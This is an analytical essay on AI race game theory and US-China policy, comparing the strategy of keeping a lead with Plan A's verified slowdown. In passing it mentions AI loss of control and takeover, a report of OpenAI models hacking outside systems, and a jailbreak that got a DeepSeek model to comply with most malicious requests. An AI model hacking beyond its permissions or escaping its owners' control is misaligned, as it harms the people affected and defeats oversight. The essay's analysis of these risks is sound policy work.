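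Emery-Xu and colleagues find something similar when states differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. A careful state chooses less safety when its rival is careless than when its rival is also careful. They suggest that autocracies may be the careless ones, but their evidence is that democracies try harder to limit casualties in war, which is only indirect evidence about AI.

### The unilateralist's curse

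Disagreement about danger can cause trouble even among actors with no enmity at all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants the common good and any member can take some step alone, such as releasing a dangerous technology. Each member judges independently whether the step is worth taking. If the step is in fact harmful and each of N members has a probability p of wrongly approving it, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

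1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 41%. The most optimistic actor decides for everybody, and that actor is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased.

Joseph Rotblat's case shows how a race can reduce safety. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

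Bostrom and colleagues propose that an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's excess. It can do this without talking to the others, by asking what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group. Its decision makes a difference only in that case. In one of their examples, where estimates have a standard error of 1, each actor in a pair should proceed only if it estimates the benefit to be above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1.

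*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects all agents. The objection has some merit, because actors who correct for the curse largely escape it, but AI developers may not do so. An actor that holds back for the group's sake may also fall behind in a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even actors who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

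The 41% figure assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers who read the same research and run similar tests will often make the same mistakes, and if their errors coincided completely, the figure would be 10%. The curse also works in reverse when every member of a group has to agree. If a treaty needs all its signatories to ratify it, for example, the most pessimistic one can block it even if it is a good idea.

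### When information helps

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the scores of two states, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55% of the time when m is 1 and about 88% of the time when m is 10. Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because each bit of skimping buys a larger chance of victory.

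The value of m also determines whether openness is more dangerous than secrecy. Public knowledge of capabilities discourages states that are far behind but provokes those that are close. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, openness was more dangerous when m was above about 6, and secrecy was more dangerous below that. Emery-Xu and colleagues think m tends to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and to rise as this becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, for example, when physicists were still publishing important results, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons.

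Secrecy can frighten a state into racing against a rival that is actually behind. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one historical case for each combination of secrecy and gap between rivals, so the cases show that these mechanisms are possible but not how common they are.

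Information looks even more helpful when players can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and the risk grows as it gets further ahead. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race. If the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk, keeping pace is the only equilibrium of this kind. Hiding new capabilities for a time makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

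This is consistent with the 2013 result. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use what they know only to decide how much to skimp on safety. A firm that can see its rival slow down can also slow down in return. Which model fits better depends on how much time developers would have to react, and a fast takeoff would be closer to the single-choice model.

### Why safer technology may not lower the risk

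Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that better safety techniques may not make a race less dangerous. In their model, states decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If no state is yet deploying the riskiest version, making it safer also makes it more tempting to deploy. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel or reverse the benefit of the safety improvement.

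Suppose a state can deploy a modest system with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 40% chance. It chooses the modest one because it considers 40% too risky. Researchers then halve the powerful system's risk to 20%, and the state deploys it, which quadruples the risk to everyone. If the researchers had cut the risk to 2%, everyone would have gained. Halving the risk would also have been an improvement if the state had already been deploying the powerful system.

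The effect of a safety technique therefore depends on which systems developers are holding back and why, so the result is not an argument against safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is more encouraging, because faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain in its model. Even so, the racing equilibrium can persist when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

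Stafford and colleagues also find that a larger gap between leader and follower is not always safer. When enmity is high, a capable follower that is slightly behind may gamble on an unsafe system, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. People who think an AI race is inevitable often have this structure in mind, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes the comparison.

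The stag hunt is the main alternative. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each wants to stay if the other stays and to leave if the other leaves, so the hunt fails only when they don't trust each other to stay.

A player's belief about danger can turn one game into the other. In this example, two countries each choose to pause or race, and x is a country's expected loss from an AI disaster if anyone races. The table gives the payoff to "you".

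| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 3 | −x |
| You race | 5 − x | 2 − x |

If its rival races, a country does better by racing too, whatever x is, because the disaster threatens it either way. If its rival pauses, the country does better by racing only when x is below 2. A country that puts x at 1 is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and a country that puts it at 3 is in a stag hunt, even though both face the same technology.

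When the two estimates differ, the less worried country determines the outcome, because it will race and the more worried country then does best to race too. If the more worried country isn't sure what its rival believes, it should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above 2/x. This threshold is 67% when x is 3 but only 20% when x is 10, so a country that sees great danger needs much less confidence that its rival will pause.

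Several papers model states as players in a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look necessary, especially that the winner gains a decisive military advantage, also make it catastrophically dangerous. States that understood this would face a problem of trust. According to a summary by the finance researcher David Tan, the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

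Even in a prisoner's dilemma, players may cooperate if they expect to meet again. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, applies a standard condition: the weight that players give to the next round, relative to this one, must be at least

(defection − cooperation) / (defection − punishment),

where each term is a payoff. In the table with x = 1, these payoffs are 4, 3 and 1, so a weight of one third is enough. But a country that expects to win outright this round has no next round to worry about.

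### Models in which beliefs differ

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a larger catastrophe does not deter racers once a race is under way. A player compares being the first to deploy AGI with being second. The first gets nearly all the benefit, but both suffer equally if the AGI is misaligned, so that harm cancels out of the comparison. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

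Tan considers only the column of the table in which the rival races. The loss from ruin does cancel there, but only if the rival would deploy at once and no more safely. If one side's delay led both sides to test more, the loss would no longer cancel.

Tan then lets each player believe that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. This adds a term to the advantage of going first:

R × (π_self − π_rival),

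where R is the cost of ruin and each π is the probability, as the player sees it, that the AGI is safe. Suppose ruin would cost 100, and a developer gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 80%. It then has an extra reason worth 10 to deploy first, and the reason grows with R. Two developers who each believe this can't both be right, but both will hurry. This suggests a limit to the hope that racers will slow down once they all take the danger seriously. A rival who is complacent about AI and a rival who is complacent only about its own AI can do similar harm.

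Tan proposes sharing the prize or making developers liable for unsafe deployment, though liability could not be enforced after an extinction. The game-theoretic analysis behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to liability. In its model, a player who wins by unsafe means bears a private risk. When that risk is 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safely and respond to unsafe play with unsafe play. Always playing safe is never part of an equilibrium, because a rival can play unsafely once, stay half a step ahead and win with almost no risk.

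*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop permanently but suspect that the other may be a type that never stops. It focuses on the case where each firm would prefer to stop if its rival also did. When the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, if neither firm is the type that never stops, they are very unlikely to race forever.

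At moderate levels of trust, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, which destroys the good equilibrium. Only much faster detection restores it. Partly improving the monitoring used to verify an agreement could therefore weaken the agreement.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states that choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. If both expect very great harm from losing control, both pause. If both expect little harm, they race, especially when neither is far ahead. Between these extremes, the game may be a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching the other's choice, or the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational under a wider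 range of conditions, because racing may win nothing.

They argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters and opinion polls. In their model, though, only the two governments' perceptions matter, and a poll of Americans is indirect evidence about one government and no evidence about the other. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

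### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness, so the formulas give exact answers only from invented inputs. The lead is a little easier to estimate. In the original model, complete precautions set a team back by one unit, so D is the lead divided by the time those precautions would take. For an eight-month lead, D is 0.2 if complete precautions take 40 months. If they take eight months, D is 1 and the lead is long enough for complete safety. Researchers disagree far more about how long complete precautions would take than about the size of the lead.

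The trade-off between safety and speed is too simple, because some safety work makes a system more useful and, beyond some point, extra delay may not make it any safer. Most of the models also have only two players, each treated as a single decision-maker. None of the calculations above includes a government that can regulate the racers or a rival who steals the leader's model weights.

The order of moves can matter a great deal. In Armstrong's model, the teams choose simultaneously. In the complacent-rival example, the leader wins with safety of 0.25 and expects a payoff of 0.25. If the leader could first bind itself to complete safety, the follower would win with safety of just under 0.8. The leader's expected payoff would rise to about 0.48, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 20%. A careful leader might do better by letting the follower win, but only if its enmity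 is as low as in the example and it can bind itself to a promise it will later want to break.

Many race models also assume that the winner gains a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that losing would be much less frightening if AI gave no such advantage. Enmity would then be lower and the leader could take more safety precautions, so the size of the winner's advantage matters as much as the size of the lead.

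Finally, the leader in the 2013 model uses its whole lead for safety, because the model includes no other use for it. A real company could use its lead to win customers or to get further ahead, and its investors may prefer that.

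## The case for keeping the lead

In the race models, a developer that is further ahead can be more careful. Supporters of keeping the lead think the same is true of the real race. They expect rivals to keep developing AI whatever anyone else does, so they want the more careful or more democratic side to stay ahead, use its lead to make AI safe, and set the rules. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have argued this at length. The US government also wants the lead but has said less about how it would use it.

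### The argument in its holders' words

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason he gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also expects great benefits from AI and thinks people can build it safely.

Part of the fear is military. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each assigned to military strategy, drone production and weapons research. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, adds that authoritarian rulers have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression,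 and that AI could remove that limit.

Supporters of keeping the lead also argue that it helps safety. In February 2025 ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, asked Amodei how someone who had warned about races came to favour export controls. He replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed". He said that if the United States and China are neck and neck at every stage, both will have rational grounds to keep pushing, and nothing will hold them back. Anthropic adds that governments in a close race may avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind.

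President Trump said on 13 September 2026 that he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", and that winning would help address the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two weeks later he ruled out slowing down or working with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (Al Jazeera, 2026, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*).

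Amodei and Trump both want the United States to keep its lead in AI, but Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that developers improve their models more slowly. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that developers could coordinate this without giving up the lead.

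### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic expects transformative AI to exist by 2028. In its first scenario, the United States has tightened chip controls, disrupted distillation and sped up its own use of AI. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, so when an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use this time to set rules. Because democracies have the best AI, more countries side with them, and the United States gains leverage to bring China into agreements on AI governance.

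In the second scenario, the United States has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers gain access to more critical infrastructure abroad. Chinese data centres running cheap, good-enough models win customers in poorer countries.

Anthropic's scenarios differ mainly in what American policymakers do. In none of them does the United States keep its lead but lose control of its own AI, or China respond to the widening gap with force. Those are the cases where critics expect the strategy to fail, so the scenarios illustrate the argument but do little to test it.

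Anthropic also has money at stake, since limits on chips and distillation hold back its Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Critics cited by The Decoder mention its $200 million Pentagon contract. None of this makes the argument wrong, and Amodei also asks for mandatory tests that could block Anthropic's own releases. But Anthropic's claims about Chinese copying and the effectiveness of chip controls need support from people who do not compete with Chinese companies.

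### Four assumptions

The strategy has four load-bearing assumptions:

- The leader can keep its lead.
- It will spend the lead on safety.
- It can control its own AI.
- The rival would misuse victory.

If the lead cannot last, trying to keep it may only speed everyone up. If the leader uses its lead to develop new products, or cannot control what it builds, being first makes nobody safer. And if a Chinese victory would be tolerable, there is much less reason to accept the dangers of a race.

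### Ways to keep a lead

Export controls are the main tool. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019 and of AI chips in 2022, then tightened the chip rules in each of the next three years, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped exports of compute to most other countries, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule.

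The controls matter because China cannot yet make enough good chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Shah and colleagues cite fourfold annual growth in training compute and a halving every eight months of the compute needed for the same performance. Together, these rates increase effective compute about 11-fold a year. An 11-fold advantage would therefore amount to a lead of roughly a year, if both sides have equally good algorithms and devote the same share of their chips to training. This is the bottom of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. To reach the top, American companies would also need better algorithms and need to keep them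 secret.

Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, and close gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes one proposed remedy for smuggling, the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms in exported chips. These might include regular checks of the chips' location through a server.

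To prevent theft, Amodei would require developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards, hire people to test their systems by attacking them, and work with the government against the most capable thieves. Anthropic wants a law that makes distillation clearly illegal, and it wants American developers to get help sharing information about those who attempt it.

The United States also has to build data centres, which need land, power and permits. CNAS warns that permitting rules could keep the energy supply below what large AI data centres need. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, recommends that Congress ensure companies can build data centres in America. Local opposition may be harder to overcome than permitting rules. Superville and Tang report that many communities are trying to block data centres and that politicians in both parties are distancing themselves from the projects.

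Amodei would do this through a coalition of democracies that share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join once they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

### How long the lead is

The current lead is much shorter than the one in Anthropic's first scenario. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the open-weight gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In April,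 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind.

These figures come from different tests of different models, so they do not show that the gap shrank from eight months to three. They also cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, and it says that Chinese companies are also increasingly keeping their best models private, so the true gap could be longer or shorter. Still, a gap of three to eight months is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim to be leading "by a lot".

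In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a more basic difficulty and questions how a small lead in model quality would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. Anthropic partly agrees, since in its second scenario China makes up for slightly weaker models by using them better.

### How it leaks

Some restricted chips reach China directly. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker, and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Huang's statement is stronger evidence than the same statement from Anthropic, because Nvidia profits from selling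 chips and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without bringing them into China. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on such chips in South-East Asian data centres. US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, gives rivals some of the capabilities that the leader's chips have already produced. Anthropic says Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of this in September 2026, but how much it has helped them is uncertain. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted a US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the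 narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Restricting China's access to chips and its copying of American models could widen the gap considerably if these explain most of China's progress, but not if Chinese researchers would have kept up anyway. Some of the best evidence for Anthropic's side comes from Chinese executives. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results.

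Phenomenal World (2025), however, says the chip rules are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have held it back. The controls could do both, hurting China now and helping its chip industry later. Anthropic responds that Beijing was spending heavily on chips long before the controls and that Chinese companies remain far behind. The later effect would matter less if transformative AI arrives before China can supply its own chips.

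### Whether the leader would spend it on safety

Anthropic has some evidence that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

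But a company can be more careful than DeepSeek and still not be careful enough. On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves companies legally free to break it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

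American companies also race one another, and a lead over China does not slow that race. Amodei admits a tension in Anthropic's own position. A leading company can pull others towards better practices, but its lead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, but one company's delay gives little assurance about the others.

### What a close race implies

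In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) agree with Amodei that a close race is dangerous but draw the opposite conclusion. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent has ten miles to go, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

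Suppose, for illustration, that a country values sole victory at 1, defeat at −3 and a cooperative outcome at 0.5. If its chance of winning is p, racing is worth

p − 3 × (1 − p),

which is better than cooperating only if p is above 87.5%. Now add a 10% chance that the winner loses control of its AI, and count this as being as bad as defeat. A country with a 95% chance of coming first would then expect 0.42 from racing, so it should prefer to cooperate.

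Those who favor keeping the lead answer that better policy can raise p, and they doubt that a cooperative outcome worth 0.5 is available, because a rival may cheat. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. A large US lead may make China more willing to talk, but Trump's refusal to cooperate suggests that it can also make the leading country less willing.

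Goldstein and Salib allow one exception, which is that the side already winning should race harder if each step ahead is worth more than the last, as it would be in a takeoff. Amodei says AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, which is the kind of momentum they have in mind. But their exception favours a side with a substantial lead, and a three-month lead may not be enough.

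### How the competition looks from China

At the September 2026 summit in Washington, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to the *Manila Times* report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China plans to spread AI through its economy, but its military and security agencies also want AI for attack and defence, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

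Beijing discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington approved limited exports. An article in Lawfare takes this as a sign that China is not sprinting towards AGI, but discouraging purchases would also make sense for a country preparing for a long competition without American suppliers.

It is harder to judge whether China would misuse a victory. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data to control the population. This is strong evidence about how the Chinese government would treat its own citizens, but weaker evidence about what it would do to other countries. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that the companies building China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. Anthropic replies, in effect, that the army can still use civilian companies'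 models, and cites the army's use of DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

The American lead can look threatening to people in China. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while its opponent had mounted a Gatling gun.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the main objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would bring the decisive military advantage that makes racing attractive, it would also bring a serious danger of war, of losing control of the AI, and of concentrated power at home.

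War becomes more likely because a country that expects to become defenceless has a reason to attack while it still can. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns in particular of nuclear instability. The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing might move against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Anthropic instead expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It also rejects the image of a race with a finish line, and without one there may be no obvious last moment to strike. This is a reasonable reply if the lead grows gradually and gives modest advantages. It is less convincing if rivals would become as helpless as Amodei's swordsmen, because a country that expects to be that helpless in three years has a reason to act in the first year.

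Loss of control is a danger because an AI that could defeat a major army might also defeat its owners if it had the wrong goals. Racing leaves less time to check its goals, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would make technical safety research less likely to succeed. Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers work, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Supporters of keeping the lead can add that export controls lengthen it by slowing the follower, so the leader doesn't have to speed up. This is their best answer to Katzke and Futerman, who argue against an all-out race. But Amodei wants an extra year or two, and the measured lead would provide only three to eight months.

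The third problem is that whoever directs a superintelligence that can dominate other countries could also use it to dominate their own country's citizens. Amodei accepts this and worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or companies. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, have courts and legislatures oversee their use abroad, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's. These safeguards would need new laws, and he says Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from "an amusing toy" to his country of geniuses.

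Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. If they are right, the trap is less dangerous. This may be the most comfortable position for those who want to keep the lead, and it is close to Anthropic's description of an "ongoing contest for advantage". But anyone who takes it can no longer argue that second place would mean subjugation.

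## The case for a verified slowdown

A country that is ahead can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, and the measured American lead is three to eight months. If China slowed down at the same time, the slowdown could last years. Supporters of a verified slowdown want the two countries to agree to this, and to inspect each other's data centres closely enough that neither has to rely on the other's word.

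The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its lead author, Thomas Larsen, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that developing superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

### A recommendation in the form of a story

Plan A is a year-by-year story of 2027 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". Without the plan, the project expects superintelligence in about 2030. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario and its supplements, reports that five of the six authors estimated the chance that governments will follow the plan, with answers from 3% to 15%.

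The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its ground rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the United States makes only good decisions, because the authors want to show what those would look like. Every other country follows its own interests and cheats when that serves them. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan, complained that readers cannot tell which events the authors want and which they merely expect. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* admits that the format makes this hard to avoid, and says the project wrote a supplement on the plan's assumptions partly to clear up the confusion.

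At least four assumptions are load-bearing:

- AI will soon automate AI research, and an intelligence explosion will follow unless governments prevent it.
- Building the most capable systems takes so many chips that governments can find nearly all of them.
- Washington and Beijing will both come to prefer a deal to a race.
- Alignment is too hard to solve in a few months, but researchers can solve it in about a decade.

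The case for a verified slowdown depends on alignment falling within a narrow range of difficulty. If alignment is easy, the slowdown is unnecessary, and if alignment is extremely hard, the agreement will probably collapse before anyone solves it.

### How the deal would work

In the story, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American election. In 2029, the new president proposes a joint regulatory system to China, and China accepts.

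The two governments first take control of the supply of new chips. Alexander thinks this is the easy part, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. The governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends auditors to check.

Next they agree on where the existing chips are. According to Hamamoto, companies that have bought at least $100 million worth declare their holdings, chip factories declare their sales, and analysts from many countries compare the lists. Inspectors visit the sites. Meanwhile, nobody may train a new model, though companies can keep running existing ones. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI compute.

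The chips then go into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect, and equipment there monitors what the chips are doing. This equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop.

Research resumes in 2030 under a rule the project calls total research transparency, which requires companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, but not the weights. Regulators ban methods that look dangerous, and AI improves mainly because companies use more chips. The project prefers progress from chips because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm that has leaked. A secret AI programme can also copy a published algorithm far more easily than it can acquire a hundred thousand chips.

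Publication should itself slow the search for better algorithms, since a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can also use. The effect may be small, because researchers like to publish and a company that can promise to let them may attract better ones. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader quotes co-author Romeo Dean as conceding that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

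The two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders because the algorithms are public. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the governments stop raising the ceiling. Developers keep these systems contained in secure data centres until researchers have good reason to trust them. During the pause, researchers work on alignment with the systems' help. In 2040 regulators decide that the systems are trustworthy and begin to hand over institutions to them. The handover continues until people can no longer shut all the systems down. A careful advance to superintelligence follows.

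Eli Lifland, another co-author, compared Plan A with an all-out race. He estimates that the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that could overpower humanity would last about six years under Plan A and about one year in a race. In that time, he estimates, safety researchers would do the equivalent of a million years of work under Plan A, compared with 200 in a race. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, but the difference between the two scenarios is the plan's main attraction. Amodei hopes to gain less time than this, an extra year or two.

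### Why the plan does not go slower

If six years are better than one, sixty might seem better still. Alexander gives three reasons for finishing within a decade or two.

First, the deal may collapse. The START treaties limited American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If the governments wait fifty years and the deal then breaks down, they will be back in a race.

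A covert project may also catch up, though the AI Futures Project calculates that a country training AI on hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Third, hardware and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might train one.

Alexander adds his own point that delay has a downside even if the deal holds, because advanced AI could help prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks the delay should therefore last decades at most.

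Only the possibility that the deal collapses supports Plan A's particular timetable. The other two reasons would also support shrinking the world's stock of chips, which would make covert projects and cheap training harder. Plan A instead lets the stock grow enormously, which has drawn the most serious objection to the plan.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, warns that compute built during a slowdown to help study an intelligence explosion could end up fueling one. If the deal breaks down, whoever restarts the race will have far more chips than anyone had when the deal began. Davidson compares this to people who stop a fire at the gates of their city and then build huge structures out of dry wood to help them study it.

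In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, which makes about a hundredfold in all. It grows by roughly another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion k times faster, then after n tenfold increases it is

kⁿ

times faster. Davidson takes k to be about 5, which he attributes to the AI Futures Project. A collapse in 2033, after two tenfold increases, would make the explosion 25 times faster. A collapse in 2040, after four, would make it 625 times faster, which he rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

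These results are very sensitive to k. The AI Futures Project's list of open questions, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, gives a best guess that ten times less compute would make the explosion 6 times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Over four tenfold increases, a k of 3.5 gives a speed-up of about 150, which shrinks the year to about two and a half days, while a k of 8 gives about 4,100, which shrinks it to about two hours. The estimate is also for a cut in compute, and nobody knows whether it applies to a ten-thousandfold increase.

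AI research probably won't make a year of progress in one day. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps in research cannot run in parallel. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but it still has to wait a week for the first results. To progress that fast, the company would have to avoid nearly every such delay. The figure for 2033 is easier to believe and still alarming, because governments would have two weeks to respond.

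Davidson describes two other conditions that could fuel a race during a slowdown. Companies will have published methods that regulators later banned, so a cheat could start using them at once. More companies and countries will also have enough chips for an intelligence explosion. Each will know that the others could overtake it within days, which gives it a strong reason to go first.

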